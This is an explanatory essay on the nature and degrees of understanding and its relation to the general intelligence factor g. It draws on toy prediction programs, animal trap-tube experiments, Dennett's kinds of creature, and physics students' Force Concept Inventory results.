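# What understanding is, whether it comes in degrees, and how it relates to the general intelligence factor g

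## Understanding, intelligence and g: the terms and the questions

To understand something is, roughly, to grasp how its parts relate to one another. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study understanding, and they disagree about what a person, an animal or a machine must have to count as understanding something. Its relation to intelligence is also unsettled, partly because "general intelligence" has several meanings. Psychologists use the phrase for g, a statistic they derive from people's scores on mental tests. Others use it for the range of tasks a system can do, or for success at reaching goals.

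In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) illustrate the disagreement about understanding with two imaginary computer programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP finds the time in a table of past observations and returns the distance recorded for it. EQUATION computes the distance as ½ × g × t², where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second (unrelated to the psychologists' g). For a fall of two seconds, EQUATION returns 19.6 metres. Because the formula ignores air resistance, its answers can be slightly off where LOOK-UP's observations are not. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

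Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP, because he or she considers performance on the test at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode picks EQUATION, viewing a test score as only indirect evidence of understanding and believing that the formula captures something about how objects fall that the table contains at best implicitly. They agree about both scores and how both programs work, but disagree about whether a score constitutes understanding or is only a sign of it, so running the same test again would not help them.

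### Ability and internal structure

Dr Benchmark holds that understanding something consists in what a system can do with it. Philosophers who favour such ability-based accounts disagree about which abilities matter. Some say prediction or problem-solving, and others say answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

Someone with an ability-based account can rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP without looking inside either program, provided they count handling new cases as a relevant ability. If the table lists only whole seconds and someone enters 2.5, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry and fails. Chen and colleagues observe that AI researchers often build tests from cases unlike the training material and treat failure on them as a failure of understanding. If Dr Benchmark made a mistake, it may have been in the choice of test.

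The harder problem for this account is inferring a general ability from a finite set of answers. EQUATION's success on falls in a vacuum might show some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Further tests narrow the possibilities, but an ability always covers more cases than anyone has tried. Scores can also mislead once developers tune a system to a well-known test, because tuning raises the score whether or not the ability improves.

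Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding means having the right internal structure, such as a representation of how the target's parts depend on each other. EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance and LOOK-UP does not, even over the range where their answers agree. AI researchers often call this kind of structure a world model, meaning an internal structure that mirrors how the target works and that the system uses to predict it. Chen and colleagues cite two real cases. In the first, researchers trained a language model on legal move sequences from Othello and recovered the state of the board and the rules of play by probing the model's internal states. In the second, another group studied a system trained on taxi routes, which predicted routes well even though the street map implicit in its predictions contained impossible streets. The taxi system does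 well on an ability-based account that looks only at route prediction, but on a model-based account it is doubtful that the system understands the city.

Model-based accounts also have a weakness, because a person may have the right internal structure without it guiding their behaviour. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Few people would say this person understands the law. The obvious fix is to require that the structure guide behaviour, but this makes understanding depend partly on ability again. Some philosophers accept that result and defend hybrid accounts. In practice, researchers also often infer internal structure from patterns of performance, so evidence for the model-based account can be less independent of test scores than Dr Decode would like.

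Both accounts allow understanding to come in degrees, but "deeper" means something different on each. On one model-based view, deeper understanding rests on more basic principles. For example, Newton's laws of motion go deeper than Kepler's laws because Kepler's laws follow from them. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding shows in performance that is better or covers a wider range of cases. The two measures can rank two systems in opposite orders, as they do with LOOK-UP and EQUATION on the original test.

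### History and experience

Some philosophers add a requirement about how the structure or ability came about. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. The system has never talked with a second woman named Alex, who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If it seems right that the system understands only the first Alex, then causal history matters, since nothing else distinguishes the two cases.

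The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reviews a parallel dispute among philosophers about people. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines someone reading a history book full of errors, whose dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. He holds that this reader could still understand the period, because the reader's picture of it is accurate and coherent. Duncan Pritchard disagrees, holding that understanding requires reaching an accurate picture by a reliable route. The dispute is also relevant to LOOK-UP. If its entries are measurements, they connect the program to real falling objects in a way that lucky guesses would not, even if the guesses were identical to the measurements.

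Understanding may also require conscious experience. A mother may tell her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is, meaning that the girl has not felt it, even if she can define it. The same thought may partly explain the appeal of the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book. However, the feeling of having understood is a poor guide to whether one has. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly mistaken. Findings like his are evidence against treating that feeling as understanding, but not against the claim that one must have felt something like grief to understand a grieving person.

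### Systems, targets and kinds of understanding

Chen and colleagues recommend putting every claim in the form "S understands T", where S is the system and T the target, because both can change partway through an argument. Someone who asks whether language models understand language could mean a whole class of programs, one trained model, a trained model with internet access, or a model together with a person who coaches it through a problem. The model and coach together may understand a logic problem that the model alone does not. Similarly, a graduate may understand a proof only with pencil and paper, and a scientific community may understand something that no single member does.

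The target matters just as much. "Language" could mean the meanings of words or the rules of English syntax, and a system might understand one without the other. On an ability-based account, there is a respectable case that LOOK-UP understands a modest target, such as how far certain objects fall through air in certain times, but a very weak case that it understands gravity. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode may disagree partly because they have different targets in mind.

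Philosophers also distinguish several achievements that people treat as one in everyday speech. A person knows that the moon's gravity causes the tides once a reliable source tells her so. She understands why the tides rise and fall when she also grasps how the moon's pull moves the water. She understands a subject matter, such as the tides or car engines, when she grasps how its many parts depend on one another.

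A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one he has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. By contrast, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who memorizes many facts from a textbook but seems to understand very little. LOOK-UP resembles that student, which helps explain why many people are unimpressed by its higher score.

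EQUATION's formula is not strictly true of objects falling through air, which raises a difficulty about truth. Linda Zagzebski uses almost the same example. The usual figure for the rate of fall in a vacuum ignores the gravity of everything except the earth, so it is not exactly true either, but she thinks that for most purposes it gives people more understanding than the far more complicated truth would. Pritchard suggests keeping understanding closer to truth by recognizing that a scientist can use a simplification without believing it. A physicist who uses ½ × g × t² knows roughly when the formula will fail. EQUATION contains nothing that marks this limit, so even Dr Decode has reason to rank the program below the physicist.

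### Three senses of general intelligence

The technical sense of the phrase goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others too. Two sets of scores correlate positively when people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and they are uncorrelated when a person's score on one doesn't help predict their score on the other. In a varied set of mental tests, almost every pair correlates positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold.

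A factor sums up such a pattern by giving each person a single score, calculated from all the tests, that captures as much as possible of what the tests have in common. The general factor that psychologists extract from people's scores on varied mental tests is g, and a test's loading is the strength of its relation to that factor. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet compares g to a general factor in athletics. If a varied group of people took many physical tests, the results would all correlate, and the factor behind them would correspond to what people ordinarily call physical fitness. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores on a set of mental tests, so much of the variation is specific to single tests or groups of tests.

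Whether anything in the mind corresponds to g is a separate question. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) explain in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that most researchers take g to be a general ability that causes the correlations. They see g as a consequence instead, because different tests draw on overlapping mental processes, and this overlap is enough to make the scores correlate. Fitness can be understood in the same two ways, since strong lungs help in many sports even though there is no single organ of fitness.

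On either reading, g describes differences among people. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, stress that it is a feature of a population sample and does not measure how general any one individual is. If everyone in a town had identical scores on every test, nobody could extract a g from the scores, however able the townspeople were. The pattern among people also need not hold within one person. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports that, in healthy younger adults followed from day to day, the general factor was less prominent in a single person's ups and downs than in the differences between people. A good day on one task was not in itself a reason to expect a good day on another.

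Breadth is the range of tasks that a single system can do. It requires no population, and it is not the same as being good at hard tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a hypothetical generic assistant that can do a wide range of things, all of them simple. They also compare two hypothetical agents with the same average score, 0.625, on six tasks. The first looks broader because it scores something on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. But when the questions are sorted by difficulty and subject area, the first agent is erratic at every level of difficulty and gets everything in one of four subject areas wrong. The second is reliable on easy questions in all four areas, and its performance falls sharply as they get harder. They call an agent "general" only if it covers all tasks up to some level of difficulty, and the second agent comes closer to that standard.

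Goal-achievement is success at bringing about specified outcomes across a range of environments. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence in these terms in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, where it measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they insist that good performance across many environments is all that matters. They also reject adding limits on time or other resources to the definition, whereas Hernández-Orallo and colleagues build their notion of generality on the assumption that resources are limited. Like an ability-based account of understanding, Legg and Hutter's definition does not depend on the agent's internal structure. It leaves open whether an agent could succeed so widely without a good internal model of its surroundings.

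Debates about artificial general intelligence mostly concern breadth and level of performance. Krakauer finds it surprising that they have largely made little reference to the psychologists' definition, which bases general intelligence on correlations between abilities and not simply on the number of abilities. A program could have great breadth, doing hundreds of tasks, but its scores would yield no correlations until someone tested other programs on the same tasks. None of the three senses mentions understanding, so any link between understanding and general intelligence needs separate evidence or argument.

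### The questions for each case

The same questions apply to each case below, from animals that must get food out of a tube to an AI model from 2026. What is the system, and what target may it understand? How far does the understanding go, and on which account of understanding? What, if anything, follows about g? Does understanding the target help the system achieve goals?

Not every case helps answer all of these questions. LOOK-UP and EQUATION give no information about g, since two programs and one test cannot yield a pattern of correlations across tests. They do show a little about goals, since LOOK-UP is better for a person who needs distances only for the times in the table, while EQUATION is better for anyone who may need a distance for another time.

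## Animals and the food tube: where understanding might begin

A bacterium such as *E. coli* can find its way towards sugar without a brain. It swims in a fairly straight line, tumbles into a new direction at random, and swims on. If the sugar concentration has been rising, it swims for longer before the next tumble, so on average it drifts towards the source. The bacterium does this without being able to explain, as a biologist can, why it is a good way to find food.

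The philosopher Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls this competence without comprehension. He thinks such competence is everywhere in the living world and comprehension is almost always optional. He considers comprehension partial and variable where it appears, even among humans, and expects that it grew gradually.

Dennett also holds that we should not credit an animal with comprehension if competence alone can explain what it does. Doing so would be "extravagant anthropomorphism". *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (Clatterbuck, 2018) calls this rule Dennett's Canon. It descends from the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's rule, proposed in the 1890s, that researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Dennett starts by assuming that an animal lacks human-level comprehension, though evidence can overturn this assumption,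 so the burden of proof falls on people who say that the animal understands. The rule cannot show that they are wrong, because the simpler explanation is sometimes false.

It can also be hard to tell when competence is enough. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts an earlier version of the rule but wants more guidance on applying it. He imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement cover everything it does, so we don't need to mention thoughts about food. Another animal might get food in many different ways, in surroundings that share only the availability of food. No list of stimuli and movements would show what those episodes have in common. Bennett calls this requirement the unity condition, and he thinks animals can meet it to different degrees. His subject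 is beliefs and desires, but the same condition suggests testing for understanding by checking whether an animal still succeeds when everything about a problem changes except the principle behind it.

### Four kinds of creature

Dennett's account of how minds developed starts from an argument in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (Dennett, 1974). A psychologist who explains intelligence by putting a clever little person at the controls of the brain is reasoning in a circle and has explained nothing. Natural selection avoids this problem because it produces good designs by generating variants and keeping those that work, with no intelligence at any step. Dennett later described four kinds of creature that carry out this process in different places, which he called the Tower of Generate and Test.

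Darwinian creatures are at the bottom. Mutation generates variants with different inherited behaviour, and survival and reproduction test them. The sugar-seeking bacterium's lineage, for example, can evolve to swim more effectively over many generations, but a single bacterium cannot change the swimming rule it inherited.

Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also learn during their lives. They try actions and repeat the ones that turn out well. A rat that happens to press a lever and receives food will press it more often. The roboticist Winfield (2007) points out a drawback in *Walterian creatures*: a predator may eat the animal while it is testing a bad idea.

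Popperian creatures generate possible actions internally and test them against a model of their surroundings, so they can reject some bad ideas before acting on them. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote of letting our hypotheses die in our stead. A crow that worked out the steps of a tool problem before touching any tool would be a Popperian creature. In *Folk Physics for Crows?*, the psychologist Taylor (2020) reports clear evidence that New Caledonian crows can plan in this way.

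Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use words and other cultural tools to draw on ideas that other people have generated and often tested. Someone who asks a carpenter to join two planks benefits from years of trial and error without having to go through them. Gregorian creatures can also think about their own models and consider which one suits a problem or whether two conflict. Dennett believes that only humans are fully Gregorian.

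If understanding depends on having a world model, Popperian creatures are the obvious place to look for its beginnings, since they are the first to have one. Clatterbuck reads Dennett as holding that a creature can use such a model without comprehending it, and that genuine comprehension is uniquely human. That reading is hard to reconcile with Dennett's remark that comprehension is partial and variable, unless the partial kinds fall short of what he means by "genuine".

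Real animals may not fit the tower neatly. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, reports that Taylor and the psychologist Russell Gray worried that it resembles the old scale of nature, which ranks every species above or below the others. Evolution instead produces branching trees. Godfrey-Smith answers that a tree can still contain something like a tower if one ability always appears before another.

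Godfrey-Smith suggests another kind of creature between the Darwinian and the Skinnerian. Humean creatures, named after David Hume, learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food. They can learn this without trying out any action. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can do it. Bees, crabs and crickets can also learn from the consequences of their actions, but the survey he relies on has no reports of this in spiders or wasps, although both can learn that one event predicts another. Taken at face value, the survey shows that every Skinnerian creature is also Humean and that many Humean creatures are not Skinnerian, which is the pattern a tower would produce. But failed experiments often go unpublished, so the missing cases may only be unreported. It can also be unclear which kind of learning an animal has shown. A rat that presses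 a lever for food may have learned that the experience of pressing predicts food, which would make its learning Humean.

### The trap tube

The trap tube tests whether an animal that succeeds at a task understands why its actions work. The experimenter puts a piece of food in a clear horizontal tube with a hole in its floor and a small trap beneath. The animal has to push the food out with a stick. Inserting the stick at the end farther from the food pushes the food away from the hole and out of the tube, while inserting it at the nearer end pushes the food into the trap.

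*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Visalberghi and Limongelli, 1994) tested four capuchins on this task. All four could already push food out of a plain tube. Each monkey had 140 attempts. Three never did better than chance. The fourth, Rb, improved and succeeded on 95% of the last 60 attempts.

Further tests showed that Rb was following the rule of inserting the stick at the end of the tube farther from the food. When the experimenters moved the trap away from the middle of the tube, so that the rule was often wrong, Rb kept following it and succeeded only 20% of the time. On an ability-based account that counts only the original task, Rb understood the tube quite well, but there is little reason to say that Rb understood how the trap works at all. The rule was enough to get food as long as the apparatus stayed the same, much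 as LOOK-UP is enough for someone who only needs the distances in its table.

Chimpanzees did somewhat better. *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995) reports that two of five chimpanzees learned the task. With the trap off-centre, one of the two made one mistake and the other made three in 30 attempts. The experimenters concluded that these chimpanzees were not using a distance rule and probably understood how their action caused the outcome. But both made errors early in the new test, so they may have used the distance rule at first and quickly learned another when it failed.

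### The upside-down tube

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues tried a different control in experiments he described in his book *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000). Only one of their four chimpanzees, Megan, learned to avoid the trap. They then turned the tube over so that the trap was on top, where food could not fall into it. The inverted tube is meant to detect an animal that has learned a fixed rule about the hole or the distance, because such an animal will keep following the rule when it no longer needs to. An animal that understands the trap should have no preference between the two ends.

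Megan inserted the stick at the end farther from the food on 39 of 40 attempts. The researchers took this as evidence that she did not understand how the trap worked. Povinelli concluded more generally that chimpanzees notice regularities between events and act on them, but do not explain them by anything unobservable, such as gravity.

People fail the inverted tube too, which is a problem for the test. When psychologists gave ten undergraduates a set of similar tubes, the students avoided every avoidable working trap. With the traps upside down and the food nearer one end, they inserted the stick at the far end on 36 of 40 attempts, just as Megan had. When the food was exactly in the middle, they chose each end equally often. Pushing from the far end moves the food the shortest distance, which is sensible whether or not there is a trap, so the students' choices don't show that they didn't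 understand holes.

Even someone who understands a task can take a needless precaution. In another version of the task, people chose between two rakes on a table, one of them on a side with a harmlessly placed hole. Most chose the other rake, and most explained that this made losing the reward less likely. Failing the inverted tube test is therefore weak evidence that an animal does not understand, because the animal has no reason to change a harmless habit. Passing is more informative, since it shows that the animal is not following a fixed rule about the hole.

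### Rooks and crows

Transfer tasks avoid this weakness by changing the apparatus. The animal can still lose the food, but the features it may have relied on are gone or no longer useful. An animal that has learned only what the original tube looked like should fail.

In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks, Corvus frugilegus* (2006), Amanda Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton used transfer tasks to test eight rooks. Rooks do not use tools in the wild, so the experimenters put the stick in the tube beforehand, and the birds had only to choose which way to pull it. The tube had two traps, only one of which could hold the food. Depending on the version, the food passed over the other trap or dropped through it. Seven rooks solved the first version, and all of them succeeded again when the experimenters changed the look of the harmless trap. One female then passed two further tasks that shared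 no single visual cue with the earlier ones, while the other six birds failed them. The experimenters called her result suggestive. She might have understood the forces involved, but she might also have formed an abstract rule, and one bird's success is limited evidence.

In *Do New Caledonian crows solve physical problems through causal reasoning?* (2008), Taylor, Hunt and colleagues tested six New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild, on a similar tube with two traps. Three crows learned to solve it and kept avoiding the trap after the experimenters removed irrelevant features such as the blue rim of the hole. When the tube was upside down, they showed no preference for either end.

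The experimenters then gave the three crows a trap table, where they had to choose between two pieces of food, one of them behind a hole in a flat surface. The table differed from the tube in shape, colour and material, and all three crows solved it. To test whether crows are simply born wary of holes, the experimenters also gave the table to eight crows that had never seen the tube, and none did better than chance. The three crows had therefore probably learned from the tube whatever they used to solve the table. This comes closer to Bennett's unity condition than anything Rb did, because it is difficult to describe what the two problems had in common without mentioning that food falls into holes.

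The crows did fail one version of the tube. It had two holes, only one of which led to a trap with a base, so the birds needed to pay attention to the base, but they didn't. Taylor and his colleagues concluded that the crows knew food disappears into holes but did not infer the force that makes holes and bases matter. In a press release carried by Scoop, the team described the birds' cognition as "intermediate between human-like reasoning and associative learning".

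Experiments with stones gave similarly mixed results. New Caledonian crows that have learned to trigger a platform with their beaks will drop stones on it when it is out of reach. But when Taylor and colleagues offered crows heavy objects that would work and light ones that would not, the crows showed no preference. They seem to have learned that something must touch the platform, but not that it must hit hard enough.

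In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding* (Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues, 2014), crows raised the water in a tube by dropping objects into it. They preferred tubes of water to tubes of sand and sinking objects to floating ones, but they ignored the width of the tube, which affects how far the water rises. The experimenters described the crows' understanding of displacement as sophisticated but incomplete, and comparable to that of children aged five to seven.

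If understanding comes in degrees, the crows understand traps better than Rb does. On an ability-based account, they succeed in a wider range of cases. On a model-based account, they probably represent how the food relates to the hole, although nobody has looked inside their brains to check. That representation leaves out gravity. Young children also find the trap tube difficult. Horner and Whiten (2007) found that three- and four-year-olds tended to copy a demonstrator's actions whether or not those actions mattered, while five- and six-year-olds could master the task. Most of the three-year-olds will presumably understand the tube a few years later. If people develop full understanding in stages, then an animal could in principle have part of it.

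Animals may fail these tasks for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Taylor notes that they do considerably better when they can pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away. In *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, apes that moved a reward through a maze with a finger did better than apes that had to use a tool. The apes using a tool may not have had enough attention to track both the tool and the trap. Taylor concludes that there is no good evidence that crows reason about unobservable causes, but that researchers have underestimated animals before by giving them the wrong task.

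### The gaps between the rungs

These results suggest many intermediate cases between learning by trial and error and understanding a cause. Clatterbuck mainly criticizes Dennett for not fully explaining how one kind of creature evolved into the next. In his account of how Darwinian creatures became Skinnerian, neurons compete to form connections, rewards preserve some of those connections, and animals that find harmful things rewarding tend to die. But Clatterbuck finds no similar account of how Skinnerian creatures became Popperian.

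She also asks what does the testing inside a Popperian creature. The outside world cannot do it, because the animal has not acted yet. An inner judge could, but then the judge's intelligence would need explaining, and the account would be circular in the way Dennett set out to avoid.

Dennett admits the omission and sketches an answer in which an animal tests possible actions by how they feel. Thinking of an action makes the animal feel slight attraction or disgust, and it drops the unpleasant options without reasoning. His example is the Garcia effect, in which a rat that becomes ill just once after eating a food avoids that food from then on. The rat learns faster than an animal that needs many bad meals, but it is easy to trick because it relies mindlessly on the smell. Dennett describes this as a simpler substitute for a more comprehending model. In *Comment on Spurrett* (Dennett, 2018),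 he also welcomes the idea that possible actions compete in the brain, so that no judge has to choose between them.

The sketch answers the worry about circularity, because disgust can rule out an action without any understanding. It does not show that evolution took this route, and Dennett says it is not a tested theory. If he is right about the intermediate cases, though, being "Popperian" is partly a matter of degree, and it may be more useful to ask which outcomes a crow can anticipate than whether it is Popperian.

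Clatterbuck sees another problem in the step to Gregorian creatures. Dennett attributes much of human comprehension to words. But a creature can learn a word for a relation only if it can already notice that relation. If this ability counts as comprehension, comprehension came before language and some other animals may have it. If it does not, it is unclear how adding words could produce comprehension.

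Dennett replies that people become able to use words before they understand them. Children say words, notice later that they are using them, and gradually adjust what they mean to match other speakers. On his view, comprehension results from this practice, and the cooperation that language needs could have evolved alongside it. Clatterbuck also asks why no other species developed in the same way, given that dogs and captive bonobos hear human speech all their lives. Dennett tentatively suggests that something about the social lives of our ancestors may have favoured words with many uses over simple alarm calls. He does not say what it was, which makes this the weakest part of his reply.

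### A break between human and animal minds

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Povinelli disagree with Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ only in degree. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), which Clatterbuck cites, they argue that humans can represent kinds of abstract relation that other animals cannot. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (2011) explains the claim in terms of roles. On this view, an animal can see that food is moving towards a hole, but only a human can also see that the hole, the base of a trap and a gap between two tables play the same role, even though they look different.

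The crows ignored the base of the trap and the weight of objects, as this theory would predict. Their success on the trap table is harder to explain this way. A defender could say that natural selection has prepared crows to notice the visible features that usually matter, such as breaks in a surface. An animal prepared in this way could behave much as if it understood physics.

Povinelli does not think that more transfer tasks will settle the matter. According to Povinelli and Henley (2020), researchers assume that a new task is similar enough to the old one for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough that only higher-order reasoning could solve it, but there is no principled way to find that degree of similarity. Povinelli (2020), in *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?*, adds that higher-order thoughts depend on perceptual representations of objects and events,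 so an animal that had such thoughts would also have the simpler representations. This makes it very hard to design a test that only an animal with higher-order thoughts could pass.

The objection is strong, but it applies in both directions. If no behaviour could show that a crow reasons about causes, then its behaviour cannot show that it doesn't, and the case for a sharp break has to rest on something else. Comparisons with children offer some support for a break. Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014) found that two-year-olds who had only watched one event lead to another could invent an action to produce the effect themselves, while New Caledonian crows could not. Against a sharp break, Clatterbuck notes that learning symbols improves some animals' reasoning about relations. She suggests that animals may represent some relations but not others, or may track relations without comprehending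 them. Either way, humans could have a distinctive ability even if other animals have simpler forms of understanding.

### General factors in animals

Some psychologists look for an animal counterpart of g by giving many individuals of one species the same varied set of tasks. The trap-tube experiments cannot show whether one exists, because each tested only a few animals on versions of a single problem.

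Researchers dispute whether animals have a general factor. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* argues against treating an animal's abilities as one cognition, and uses woodpecker finches as an example. Some of these finches use tools and others do not, but the tool users did no better on physical problems that required no tool, such as opening a puzzle box. In a later comparison, a related finch species that does not use tools performed as well as the woodpecker finches. These results count against the idea that tool use goes with a general talent for physical problems. They do not rule out a general factor within a species, because groups can have the same average even when the individuals within each group differ consistently across tasks.

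The strength of the correlations matters as well as their direction. If scores on two tasks correlated at 0.2, one score would account for only 4% of the variation in the other (0.2 squared). A set of such tasks could still have a general factor, but it would poorly predict how an animal would do on any one of them.

Even a strong general factor would not show what the animals understood. Suppose a hundred capuchins all learned by simple association, as Rb did, but some learned much faster than others. The fast learners would do better on tubes, mazes and colour puzzles, so the scores would produce a general factor even though none of the monkeys knew why food falls into a hole. Differences in hunger or boldness could also produce one. The lack of a factor would be no more informative. A hundred crows that all understood gravity perfectly would produce none, because their scores would be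 identical, like those of the townspeople.

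## Physics students: how human understanding is graded

Crows and capuchins cannot explain their choices, so researchers have to infer what the animals understand from what they do. Physics teachers can also ask students for their reasons. In the 1980s, physicists who studied those reasons found that many students finished a course with much the same ideas about motion they had started with. The physicists then wrote tests to find out which ideas a student uses. These tests produce scores, so anyone who uses them has to decide what a student with a higher score has more of.

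### The Force Concept Inventory

Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published a widely used test of this kind in *Force Concept Inventory* (1992). The original version has 29 multiple-choice questions about simple situations and requires almost no calculation. Each question has five answers, and on all but one question, only one answer agrees with Newton's laws of motion. Most physics professors at first think the questions are trivial, and are then shocked by how badly their own students do.

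One question describes a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car, and students decide which exerts more force on the other. The wrong answers are that the truck does, that the car does, that only the truck exerts a force, and that neither exerts any force and the car gets smashed because it is in the way. The right answer is that the forces are equal, because Newton's third law states that whenever one body pushes on another, the second pushes back just as hard.

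This is hard to believe because the collision affects the car so much more. Newton's second law explains the difference. A body's acceleration equals the force on it divided by its mass, so the same force accelerates a lighter body more. Suppose the car has a mass of 1,000 kilograms and the truck 10,000, and each pushes on the other with a force of 100,000 newtons. The car's acceleration is then 100 metres per second per second, and the truck's is 10. A student who thinks the truck pushed harder has noticed a real difference but attributes it to the wrong cause.

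Hestenes and colleagues also published the share of students who chose each answer. In regular physics classes taught by a group of Arizona high-school teachers, 73% chose the truck before the course and 66% afterwards. Wells, who had developed a different way of teaching, raised the share of right answers among his students from 17% to 90%. At Harvard, 26% chose the truck even after an introductory course.

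The wrong answers come from interviews with students and correspond to 28 common misconceptions. Students who choose the truck are applying what Hestenes and his co-authors call the dominance principle. They see an interaction as a struggle in which the bigger or more active party exerts more force. Another misconception is impetus, an internal push that a moving object supposedly carries and gradually uses up. Students who believe in it say a weakening upward force acts on a ball thrown straight up as it rises, although, ignoring the air, only gravity acts on the ball once it has left the hand. After their courses, 48% of the Arizona students and 32% of the Harvard students gave the impetus answer.

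The questions cover six parts of the concept of force: the description of motion, each of Newton's three laws, how forces combine, and the kinds of force, such as friction and gravity. Hestenes and colleagues consider all six necessary for the complete concept.

Swackhamer interviewed 20 of Wells's students to check that their answers reflected their reasons. Those who had the relevant Newtonian concept rarely chose a wrong answer, but students fairly often reached a right answer for a wrong reason. Hestenes and his co-authors therefore treat any score below about 80% as an upper limit on what the student understands. They also warn that a high score means little if students have memorized the answers. The interviews support interpreting people's scores this way, but the same interpretation might not hold for a machine.

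A right answer to a single question is weak evidence of understanding too. Two of the questions concern a small car pushing a broken-down truck. When the car pushes at a constant speed, 91% of the Harvard students answered correctly that the two vehicles push on each other equally. When the car is speeding up, only 57% did, and 39% answered that the car pushes harder. By Newton's third law, the forces are equal in both cases. Some students may have reasoned that steady motion requires balanced forces, which is true of the forces on one body but is not why two bodies push equally on each other. This reasoning gives the right answer at constant speed but the wrong one when the car speeds up, just as the capuchin Rb's rule about which end of the tube to use worked only until the situation changed.

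### Solving problems without the concepts

The physicist Eric Mazur, who supplied the Harvard results, found a similar gap when he put conventional and conceptual problems on the same topic in his exams. Many students who could calculate the currents in a complicated circuit could not say whether the bulbs in a simple one would get brighter or dimmer when someone closed a switch.

Hestenes and colleagues suspect that teachers unintentionally hide this gap. Experienced teachers avoid problems their students find too hard, including many that require no calculation. Students do better when they can put numbers into an equation. For example, a student can multiply a car's mass of 1,000 kilograms by its acceleration of 3 metres per second per second to get a net force of 3,000 newtons, without knowing which forces act on the car.

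Some students still have the gap in graduate school. Of 16 first-year graduate students interviewed, only two really understood buoyancy, the upward force of a fluid on an object in it. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, which gives the size of this force, but did not understand why it is true, because they did not know that a difference in pressure produces the force.

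Three of the graduate students did not understand the third law. Hestenes, who interviewed them, asked questions until they saw that if the car and truck pushed on each other unequally, the pair could speed up with nothing outside pushing it. All three then corrected their mistakes. Like the language model with its coach, they could work out with help something they had not worked out alone.

Conventional teaching seems to do little to change these ideas, whoever does it. Seven professors who taught the same course at Arizona State University got nearly identical average scores from more than a thousand students. In 1998, Hake, in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, compared 62 introductory courses with a total of 6,542 students, who took the Inventory or an earlier version of it before and after their course. A class that starts at 80% cannot improve by 30 points, so he calculated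 each class's normalized gain, the fraction of the possible improvement that it achieved:

normalized gain = (final score − initial score) / (100 − initial score)

A class whose average score rises from 40% to 70% has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, a normalized gain of 0.5. A rise from 80% to 90% is also a normalized gain of 0.5, because the class has gained 10 of a possible 20 points.

The 14 traditional courses, which relied on lectures and standard problems, averaged a normalized gain of 0.23. The other 48, in which students spent substantial time on activities and discussion with immediate feedback, averaged 0.48. All of the traditional courses and seven of the interactive ones had gains below 0.3, and none of the 62 courses exceeded 0.7.

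Hake asked for data in talks and online, and he acknowledges that instructors with good results were more likely to reply. Instructors also classified their own courses. He wanted to know whether interactive teaching can do much better than traditional teaching, and the results are good evidence that it can. He was not trying to estimate how well the average course works.

Students in 30 of the courses also took a separate problem-solving test, and their results suggest that interactive teaching improves problem-solving as well. But two classes with the same conceptual score can differ considerably in how well they solve problems. At Arizona State, the regular course and one taught by the visiting professor Alan Van Heuvelen both averaged 63% on the Inventory, but on the problem-solving test the regular class averaged 48% and Van Heuvelen's 61%. Understanding the concepts probably helps students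 solve problems, but they also need practice in using those concepts.

### Three students

Philosophers who think that understanding comes in degrees disagree about what makes one person's understanding better than another's. Three hypothetical students illustrate the disagreement. Ana can state Newton's laws accurately from memory but often cannot tell how they apply to a new situation. Ben has never accepted the laws and has built a consistent theory from impetus and dominance, which he uses fluently to explain and predict, often wrongly. Chloe states the laws accurately and uses them fluently. Few real students are as consistent as Ben, because most people's everyday ideas about motion are vague and change with the situation.

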